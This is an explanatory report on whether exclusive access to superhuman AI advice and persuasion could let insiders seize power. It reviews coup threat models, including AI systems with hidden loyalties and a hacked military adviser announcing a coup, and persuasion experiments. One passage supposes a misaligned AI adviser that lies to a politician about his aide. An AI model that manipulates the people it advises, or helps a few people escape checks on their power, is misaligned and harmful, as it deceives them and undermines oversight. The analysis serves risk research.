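# Private Access to Superhuman AI Advice and Persuasion as a Source of Power

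## What does it mean to hold superhuman advice and persuasion privately?

Private access to superhuman AI advice and persuasion would mean that only a few people, inside an AI company or a government, could use a system that forecasts, negotiates, plans or persuades better than any human expert. The concern is that they could use it to outmanoeuvre rivals, a board of directors or a legislature, and so gain power over companies and states. Rose Hadshar's introduction to the wider debate about AI and the concentration of power, 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, starts from a world in which power is unequal but still fairly spread out: no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%. She writes that many people expect the leading AI projects to run millions of superintelligent systems within a decade, each thinking many times faster than a person.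 Whoever directs those systems might then hold a larger share of power than any firm or government has held before.

### Companies, models and insiders

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most of these are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and write text in reply to a user. A company trains and tests a model, then usually has its own staff use it before deciding whether to sell it, and in what form. According to *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, companies as of April 2025 used new models internally for months before release. Employees could use "helpful-only" versions, which have few safety restrictions, and the public later received a more restricted version.

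For some months, then, the strongest AI system in existence may be one that no outsider has tried, and outsiders may not know how strong it is. In January 2025, rumours spread that OpenAI had secretly reached artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company's chief executive posted on X to quell them. The public had little to check his word against because, according to Forethought, no rule at the time required companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

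An insider is someone, typically an executive or senior official, whose position in an AI company or government project gives them access to a system that others cannot use. Access is exclusive when only a small group can use a given capability. An engineer with a helpful-only model is an insider of a sort, but their access is not very exclusive because many colleagues have the same model.

The capability gap is how much better the privately held system is than the best one that opponents can use. "Superhuman" instead compares the system with top human experts. A superhuman adviser gives a chief executive little advantage over a board that has one just as good. A system somewhat below the best human strategists might still help against opponents who have neither the strategists nor the system. The gap can also exist when everyone can use the same model, and Forethought considers the case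 in which only a few people have the computing power needed to get the best out of it.

### Advice, forecasting, negotiation, persuasion and manipulation

Suppose an executive expects her board to vote on removing her. Forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events, such as each director voting against her or a large investor intervening. Strategic advice recommends what to do to reach a goal when other people will react, such as pressing for an early vote or waiting. Negotiation means seeking terms that parties with partly opposed interests will all accept, such as her staying on in a smaller role. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them.

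Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. The executive persuades a wavering director if she shows him accurate sales figures, but manipulates him if she has invented them. Usage in the field is looser. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* includes a remark by Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind about persuading people to eat better, offered as an example of manipulation put to good use. Under the definition used here, whether influence is manipulation depends on how it works, not on its purpose.

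A system with these abilities can advise its user, who then does the talking and bargaining herself, or it can talk to the target directly, as a chatbot does. Advice may leave no trace that the target could notice, but its effect depends on the user's skill, credibility and time. A system that talks to targets directly can hold many conversations at once, but only with people who are willing to have them. Evidence about one use is a poor guide to the other. For example, an experiment in which a chatbot shifts volunteers' opinions provides little evidence about whether the same model could have told an executive which director to call first.

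The system that talks to the person it is trying to persuade may have advantages of its own. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) describes a "familiarity asymmetry," in which the system is likely to hold data on a person's age, interests and political views, while the person can learn nothing comparable about the system. It also expects systems to be trained in sales, negotiation tactics and psychology. Both are expectations about how companies will build such products, not measured effects.

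Sometimes the two positions overlap, because an adviser can also manipulate the person it advises. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives the example of a busy politician whose AI system falsely tells him that a longtime aide is secretly undermining him. The system has also given him a great deal of advice that proved surprisingly accurate. The AI system in the example has aims of its own, but a person who controlled it could use it in the same way. An insider who controls his opponents' adviser might therefore not need a better one than theirs.

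### The argument that exclusive access could bring power

In a Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar assume AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, which they say was far beyond the systems of 2025. They argue that three conditions would then make a coup easier: AI workers loyal to a single leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Superhuman advice and persuasion fall under the third condition. They expect exclusive access to arise both when one project has capabilities that others lack and when only some people within a project can use them.

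Cost is the simplest reason the most capable AI might be concentrated in a few projects. By one estimate, the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, which few organisations can afford. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, the leading project might also quickly gain a large lead over its competitors. Governments might merge projects on security grounds, and a US congressional commission has already called for a Manhattan Project for AI. A project with a large enough lead could extend it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them.

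Access could narrow further inside the leading project. As capabilities grow more dangerous, companies will probably restrict them, but the restrictions may not bind the people at the top. A chief executive could demand unmonitored access, citing productivity or legal liability, and a head of state could do so citing national security. Many researchers have access now because their work requires it, and if AI systems took over that work, senior leaders might be the only people left with a reason to have it. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson noted that a company has exclusive access by default because it builds the system, whereas a head of state would have to intervene heavily in its development.

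Some of the routes to power that Forethought describes are military, such as designing new weapons in secret or hacking the army's existing autonomous ones. Others predate AI. Military officers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Heads of state have also removed the checks on their own power step by step from within the political system, a process that political scientists call backsliding. Exclusive access could help with backsliding by supplying strategies for winning elections by large margins, choosing allies, finding legal loopholes, and dismantling checks while keeping deniability. It could also give leaders control over what people in the country believe is happening.

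That control matters because of how military coups work. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson explained on AXRP that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side and avoid a bloodbath, so each acts on what he thinks the others will do. Plotters seize a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and rely on the lack of any denial to make the claim believable. They can succeed with perhaps a tenth of the forces, even if most of the other soldiers would prefer the old government, as long as those soldiers don't know that they share this preference. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, officers hack the AI adviser that most military personnel use and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has already succeeded. This kind of persuasion requires a channel that many people trust, but not great eloquence.

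Davidson is more cautious about private advice on its own. Asked on AXRP whether exclusive access alone would be enough for an executive coup, he called it "a lot less clear" than the route through a military made up of AI systems loyal to the president. A president with such a military would hardly need a brilliant strategist. He thought the most obvious use of a private adviser would be to help put loyal systems in place. Forethought's appendix on strategy, forecasting and persuasion also says that the size of AI's advantage over people in these areas is unclear. It recommends sharing these capabilities publicly wherever possible, because wide access to them, unlike wide access to weapons research, seems unlikely to end in catastrophe.

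The literature behind this argument is small. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey posted on the forum LessWrong and separate from Hadshar's introduction, finds that the work comes largely from Forethought and two other groups, one of them the survey writer's own. Few people have had a professional reason to attack the argument, so it is more useful to examine each part of it.

### Five links that must all hold

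Private access to superhuman advice or persuasion gives lasting power only if the ability exists, exceeds what opponents have, reaches decision-makers, and changes what they do in a lasting way.

| Link | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| The ability exists | How well does AI persuade, with and without personal data about the target? Can it predict how a person or institution will react? How good are its forecasts, its bargaining and its strategic advice? |
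| It exceeds what opponents have | How far ahead could a private system be? What is a slightly better forecast worth in a contest? |
| It reaches the people who decide | Does AI persuasion work outside experiments? How do AI companies already influence lawmakers? |
| It changes what they do | Could better advice get a small group past a board or a government? |
| The change lasts | Which laws and company rules could stop or reverse it? |

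The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its links, each conditional on the earlier ones holding. If each of the five links had a probability of 0.8, the chain would have a probability of about 0.33, and at 0.5 each it would be about 0.03. Estimating each link in isolation and then multiplying would give too low a figure, because a very large capability gap would make the system more likely both to reach decision-makers and to change their behaviour. Insiders may also replace a weak link with money or formal authority.

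*The ability exists.* Superhuman advice and superhuman persuasion may not arrive together. On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" (Lee 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). He gave no argument, but Davidson has since suggested on AXRP that models can learn what persuades people from the vast numbers of conversations they train on. He said they have much less data for learning strategic planning, because plans are carried out in complicated societies and their results take a long time to appear. He expected strategic planning to come later than coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026)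 supports the early arrival of persuasion, at least in written conversation, where it found that AI already does better than skilled people. By October 2025 Altman was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about a deliberate takeover, according to the introduction to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

*The capability exceeds what opponents have.* Other people can use AI to resist, and Forethought accepts that if everyone had the same capabilities, they could keep one another in check. Cheap persuasion could even narrow existing gaps. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes researchers on how it might help public defenders, small charities and grassroots activists against richer opponents. But the same researchers' paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, warns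 that when both sides of a contest depend on the best systems, power could flow to the companies that build and control them. An insider at such a company could then have leverage even if both sides had equally capable AI.

*It reaches the people who make decisions.* An AI adviser reaches them through the insider it advises, who may already attend their meetings. A system that talks to its targets directly needs decision-makers to use it, or else has to influence them through the wider public. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises the possibility that AI companies could use their own systems to turn public opinion in favour of continued AI development.

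*It changes what they do.* A director may find an argument convincing and still vote the other way, because she answers to shareholders, fears a lawsuit or has promised her vote to a colleague. A change of opinion is therefore weaker evidence than a changed decision. People may also act differently without changing their opinion, as in the coup example, where soldiers who dislike the plotters may still go along with them once they believe everyone else will.

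*The change lasts.* Davidson recalled on AXRP that officers who took power in Ghana later handed it back, because much of society was discontented and the country could not function without people's cooperation. He thinks very powerful AI could weaken that check by replacing the people who refuse to cooperate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter standard of proof: concentrated access does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and anyone who claims it leads there has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Hadshar offers one explanation that involves no coup. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi that courts, elections and public pressure evolved to work at human speed and may not carry over to a world of vast, fast AI workforces. In a scenario she described on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Americans go on voting and growing richer while a handful of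 people settle foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. Because nobody overturns an election, voters may never see a reason to use the powers of correction they still formally have.

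## How persuasive are current AI systems compared with skilled people?

In most experiments on AI persuasion, participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as a proposal for a new law, from 0 to 100. They then have a typed conversation with a persuader who argues for the statement, and rate it again. A randomly chosen control group discusses an unrelated subject instead. This group is necessary because people's answers drift even when nobody has tried to persuade them. If average agreement ends at 62 among people who talked to a persuader and at 50 in the control group, the effect is 12 percentage points (pp).

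An average effect of 12 pp might mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. It also doesn't show how many people switched from opposing the statement to supporting it, so some researchers count supporters instead. Researchers express the uncertainty due to chance as a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data well. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

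Researchers usually use a statistical model to make the estimate more precise. In the largest comparison with experts, the model predicts each person's final rating from their first rating, the issue, the group they joined and their number of previous conversations. It also accounts for differences between persuaders and between participants. The effect of a group of persuaders is the change in the final rating when everything else is equal.

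### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compares AI systems with skilled people in four experiments, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered each experiment, filing their planned analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick the best-looking result afterwards.

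The first three experiments concerned ten British policy proposals. The human persuaders included random workers from the survey platform Prolific, tournament winners, elite debaters and professional canvassers. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 Prolific workers who had competed over four rounds. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which proposals everyone would argue, picking those they expected to argue best. For each conversation, they earned a bonus that rose with their effect relative to the AI's, and the best of them could win £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

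| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect against control (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | About 16 hours of paid research, 7 hours of practice, coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
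| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues 7 days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Their effect was about 12.9 percentage points, more than 50% larger than that of the elite debaters. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

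The coached debaters were 43 of the original 56, who returned for a second attempt. In two four-hour sessions, they could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. They then wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points (interval −0.5 to 2.5). The gap between the debaters and the AI, measured within each experiment, shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 percentage points.

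A group average could hide an exceptional persuader, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates exceeded AI's, and the highest, for a coached debater, was 4.0 pp below it. Their method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which makes an exceptional persuader harder to detect. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 scored nominally above AI, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

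An insider, though, would want to persuade specific people who know the subject well. AI's lead was 7.0 percentage points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue beforehand and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Company directors know far more about their company than most participants knew about these policies, so the lead over a skilled human might be smaller with them. The persuaders and participants were also strangers. A director who has worked with a colleague for ten years may give that colleague's message more weight than any chatbot's. The experiments also did not test experienced negotiators or politicians.

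### Why AI won

Elite debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To find out whether speed and length explained the AI's lead, the researchers tested a version that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote roughly as much as a debater.

The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the limit daily to keep the AI's messages about as long as the debaters'. They used the formula ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p), where E is the debaters' average message length, M is the AI's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. For example, if E is 51 words and the AI has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations, the new limit is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51.

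The slowed AI had no lead over the coached debaters (0.0 pp, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). It kept people talking for as many turns as the unrestricted AI did, so shorter conversations cannot explain the loss. Compared with the unrestricted AI, participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by almost 12 points, about twice the drop in how much they enjoyed the conversation or felt understood. They found the slowed AI more human, though.

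The researchers think the explanation is claim density, the number of checkable factual claims made in one conversation. Slowing the AI cut this number from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, average claim density on a logarithmic scale accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. On this scale, going from 10 to 20 claims adds about as much persuasion as going from 20 to 40. After accounting for the number of claims, the researchers found no reliable difference between humans and AI.

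This is strong evidence that quantity matters, but weaker evidence that the number of claims alone explains persuasiveness. Slowing the AI changed its speed, length and number of claims together, and the 89% is based on 13 averages. The coached debaters' 54% increase came to about 1.6 claims, so they must have gone from roughly three claims per conversation to between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims but was only as persuasive. Either the debaters' claims were each more persuasive than the AI's, or the debaters did something else that helped.

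The data also do not show why claims persuade. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to contain the argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Accuracy seems to matter little. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up (correlation 0.05).

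The AI's lead in these experiments came from typing directly to the people it was trying to persuade. An executive who takes AI advice into a boardroom still speaks at human speed, and the experiment detected little gain among debaters who had trained with the AI. The executive would keep more of the advantage in writing, for example by sending a long memo that the AI had filled with evidence. However, the memo's recipients would have time to check it, while participants in these conversations had almost none.

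### Donations, and what remained months later

Earlier research had found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, so the fourth experiment measured donations. 18 canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each participant chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

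People who had talked to AI donated 21.3 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to a canvasser donated 6.6 pence more, a gap of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). AI increased both the share of people who gave anything and the size of the average gift. It had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. However, the stakes were tiny, and canvassers don't normally work by typing. Donating pennies is very different from casting a vote as a director, but the result does show that the effect can extend beyond ratings on a slider.

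In September 2026 the researchers contacted all participants again. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 of the 4,055 participants rated their agreement again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (interval 0.4 to 3.3) and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which was indistinguishable from zero. AI's remaining lead was 1.5 pp. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, although they used the same statistical models as before.

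The fading of persuasive effects matters most to anyone seeking a lasting change in what a population believes. An executive seeking a majority at tomorrow's board meeting needs the effect to last only a day, and the decision may remain in force after the directors change their minds back. Repeated conversations might also renew the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

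If an insider's advantage depends on having a better system, it matters which improvements make a system more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried to separate the effects of different improvements in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and they persuaded considerably more than a 200-word message written by the same model. With OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for example, the message had an effect of 6.9 percentage points, and the conversation's effect was 3.6 points larger.

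Size here means the computing power used to train a model on its huge initial collection of text. Post-training is further training that shapes how the model behaves. Prompting means giving the model written instructions, and personalisation means giving it facts about the person it is talking to.

| What changed | Comparison | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Ten times more training computation | 1.6 |
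| Post-training by the developer | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Post-training for persuasion, open-source models | Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies | 2.3 |
| The same method, proprietary models | As above | 0.6 |
| Prompting | "Use facts and evidence" against a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | With and without facts about the participant | 0.4 |

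For the third and fourth comparisons, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and the second model chose one. A simpler method, training the chatbot to imitate the most successful earlier conversations, did not reliably make it more persuasive.

The effect of size is clearest among open-source models to which the researchers had given identical post-training. Among the companies' own models, the estimate was 0.3 pp per tenfold increase in computing, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. The researchers extrapolated that even a hundredfold increase would add only 3.2 pp, less than the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. Owning the largest model would therefore give a company little advantage in persuasion, though knowing how to post-train for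 it might give a larger one.

But that knowledge may be hard to keep private. With the reply-picking method, a small open-source model with 8 billion parameters persuaded at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The data is probably scarcer, since the method relied on tens of thousands of conversations in which changes of opinion had been measured. AISI treats such data as sensitive. For the 2026 contest with experts, the researchers published only 24 example transcripts, partly because transcripts with outcomes attached could help someone train a persuasive model.

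Personalisation did little to increase persuasion, even though much public worry has focused on messages that target individuals. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The result on interaction conflicts with the *Science* experiments, where conversation had an advantage of about 3 percentage points, but a study without thousands of participants can easily miss a difference of that size.

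Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight strategies, and the instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best. Appealing to the other side's moral values and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the person's own experiences, are both well regarded by campaigners, but they did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Higher claim density was again associated with larger persuasive effects. Each additional claim corresponded to an increase of about 0.3 percentage points, and claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in effect between experimental conditions.

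The gains in persuasion came with lower accuracy. Fact-checkers and a language model judged 81% of all claims to be accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the share was 62% when researchers told it to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims themselves did not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers instructed one large open-source model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims and persuaded no better (−0.7 pp, a difference that chance could explain). AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that accuracy falls because a model that needs more and more claims runs out of reliable ones.

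Finally, the researchers estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such a system would move people by 15.9 percentage points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had started out disagreeing, but about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. A private system built with these methods could therefore be noticeably more persuasive than an ordinary chatbot, though a careful opponent might catch its errors.

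### Elections and campaign advertisements

Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than loyalty to a candidate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* that year. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Czarnek, a co-author quoted in Science in Poland, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. This was roughly four times the measured effect of advertising in the previous two elections. David Rand, another co-author, told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect".

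The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points before the 2025 elections. Rand told the news agency AFP that about one participant in ten there changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States, but added that stated intentions are not the same as votes (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). A smaller experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, produced double-digit effects. A likely reason is that most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump, while few had a firm view on psychedelics, although the experiments did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, it suggests that an insider's persuasion works best before decision-makers have taken a position.

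Participants in these election experiments knew they were talking to AI, which weakens the idea that people would dismiss its arguments if they knew the source. Vargiu and Nai note that roughly a third of the American effect remained after a month, close to the 36% to 42% that Hackenburg and colleagues found at one month in their first experiment. In every country, chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told all the chatbots to stick to facts.

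Lin and colleagues took their figure for advertising from older research. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with advertising more directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025, they assigned Americans to a chatbot, a 30- to 60-second campaign video or a placebo to test persuasion on whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. These results are changes in the share of people, so they are not comparable with the effects on the 0 to 100 scale.

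A second comparison, on raising the minimum wage, is less reliable. A technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used an effect of 9.7 points from an earlier experiment and reweighted it to match their new participants. This reduced it to 5.9 points, against 13.6 for the chatbots. Without the reweighting, the chatbots' lead would fall from 7.7 points to 3.9. In both comparisons, people also spent longer with the chatbot, which wrote a median of 614 words over seven turns, than with the video. The comparisons therefore show that a chatbot conversation is more persuasive than a short video, but a human canvasser given the same amount of time might also have beaten the video.

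In November 2025 Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with newer models but no advertisement. Of the seven models they tested across the two experiments, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 the least. Their figures only modestly support their conclusion that recent gains in general ability have made AI substantially more persuasive. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4 moved 15.9% of people in the first experiment and its successor moved 16.7% in the second. The two groups of participants were also not directly comparable.

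The results from Chen and colleagues also don't fully fit the claim-density explanation. They used the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* experiments, which told models to supply facts and evidence. It helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. When another model rated the conversations, using sources and numbers was not associated with opinion change, but urging people to act was strongly associated with it. The models may have urged action more often when participants were already warming to an argument, so this association doesn't prove that the urging changed their minds. If the instruction also weakened GPT-5.4 in the contest with experts, where every model received it, AI's measured lead there was an underestimate.

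### Why an earlier review found no difference

Results vary across studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI and people were equally persuasive on average. Because studies often use different scales, it converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between the AI and human averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. A value of 0 means no difference, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The overall estimate was 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

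The review covers studies found up to May 2025, so it predates all the experiments with the newest models. Four of its twelve estimates come from GPT-3, a model from 2020, and one from GPT-3.5. Seven involve a single written message, the format in which AI can make least use of its speed. The human persuaders varied in ability and were often whoever had written the comparison text. Nearly half of the participants came from one study, an earlier project by Kalla, Chen, Le and others, which tested the Claude models of early 2025 and found no significant gap between the chatbot and campaign advertising.

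An average difference of zero can also hide large differences between studies. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation in their results reflects real differences rather than chance. When they analyzed the model, format and subject together, interactive conversations did better than single messages by 0.49 on the g scale, a large gap. But with five explanatory factors and only twelve results, an analysis can fit almost any pattern, as they acknowledge. Their finding of no average difference is compatible with the 2026 lead over experts if conversation and newer models both matter, and the *Science* experiments provide separate evidence for each.

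The evidence that AI is more persuasive than skilled people is strongest for text conversations between strangers paid by researchers to take part. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, judges that this lead probably does not extend outside the lab.

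## Does AI persuasion work outside experiments?

Several writers accept that AI out-argued expert debaters in typed conversations but doubt that it could do much in ordinary life. Linch, writing for Forethought in October 2026, describes four levels of persuader: the median person, the median professional doing their own job, the best people alive, and superhuman. Linch's best guess, held with moderate uncertainty, is that current AI falls between the first two. The experiments alone would suggest a higher level, but Linch gives more weight to the general impression that AI persuasion has had little reach or visible effect.

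Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, grants that the best models now out-persuade the best human persuaders researchers could find, but sees no evidence of such persuasion in elections or on social media. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, suggests a reason in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and says that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

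Linch uses "persuasion" more broadly than Tadepalli does. Linch includes building relationships, capturing attention, deceiving people and changing what a whole society takes for granted. Tadepalli considers only what the experiments measure, which is giving people information and opinions directly, and sets aside cases such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations. A system could therefore excel at persuasion in Tadepalli's sense and be mediocre at much of what Linch includes.

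### What the experiments leave out

Attention was easy to get in the experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* paid people about £12 an hour to take part and excluded anyone who failed an automated check on whether they were engaging with the task. Participants could leave after the second exchange, but the typical conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. Few people would give a campaigner that long unpaid. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion", and adds that people who volunteer to discuss politics with a chatbot probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly.

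Outside experiments, the size of the audience tends to vary far more than the quality of the message. If one post is twice as persuasive as another but the weaker post reaches a thousand times as many people, the weaker post changes 500 times as many minds. A campaign must also pay to reach people, even if AI writes its messages for almost nothing. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, with the cost of reaching people included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, a saving of only about a quarter to a half.

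The use of strangers as persuaders probably handicapped the humans more than the AI, since text messages between friends can be unusually effective.

Finally, each participant heard one side of an issue in one sitting. A voter may have heard both sides for years and will hear the other party's answer within days. If both parties use equally good systems, much of the change in opinion could cancel out. But repeated conversations may persuade people more than a single sitting did.

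### The covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran the best-known live test of AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Posters award a mark called a delta to replies that succeed. The researchers' accounts posted AI-written replies without disclosing that AI had written them, and the people in the test did not know it was taking place.

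Linch reports that these accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds. OpenAI had earlier placed GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile in an offline test, in which contractors rated written arguments like those on the forum. The model therefore seems to have done better in the live setting, the opposite of what a sceptic about transfer would predict. However, the two figures are hard to compare, because the contractors rated the quality of arguments, while the forum's posters decided whether an argument had changed their mind.

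The accounts also used false identities. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a third a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Forum users had not agreed to take part in research. The researchers scrapped the study after a public backlash, so the percentile comes from unreviewed work.

Linch calls the experiment unethical but thinks its deceptions make it more realistic, because anyone using AI persuasion to seize power would probably lie too. That is a fair point, but the audience was unusually favourable. People come to r/ChangeMyView to read long arguments against their own opinions, so the accounts never had to win their attention. The experiment suggests that AI persuasion can work on people who aren't paid to listen, but it provides little evidence about people who don't want to listen.

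### Elections and influence operations

In the US midterm elections of November 2026, political advertisers spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. The project's co-director told CNA that the 2024 figure was about $50,000 (*Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*). NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that if the AI messages had been effective, Republicans should have beaten their polls, because the messages would have produced a late swing that the polls partly missed.

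This is weak evidence about the ability the experiments measured. AI mostly supplied the pictures in these advertisements. One, which showed a Democratic Senate candidate and his allies in ancient Greek costume, plotting inside a Trojan horse, has little in common with a 14-minute conversation full of facts. Polls go wrong for many reasons, and without a control group nobody can tell whether the Republicans would have lost by more without the advertisements. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, told NHPR that many of the ads failed because they were absurd, but that is only his professional opinion.

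Campaigns that used chatbots to text voters came closer to the experimental setting. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters targeted. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 12.9 percentage points, as participants in the contest with experts did, the average across all the targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points (0.017 × 12.9). The campaign's figures cover only replies, so its effect on opinion is unknown.

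Foreign influence operations have struggled to find readers too. In 2024, OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models rated five of them on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. None scored above 2, and many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. Before the 2026 midterms, the network analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles, according to CNA.

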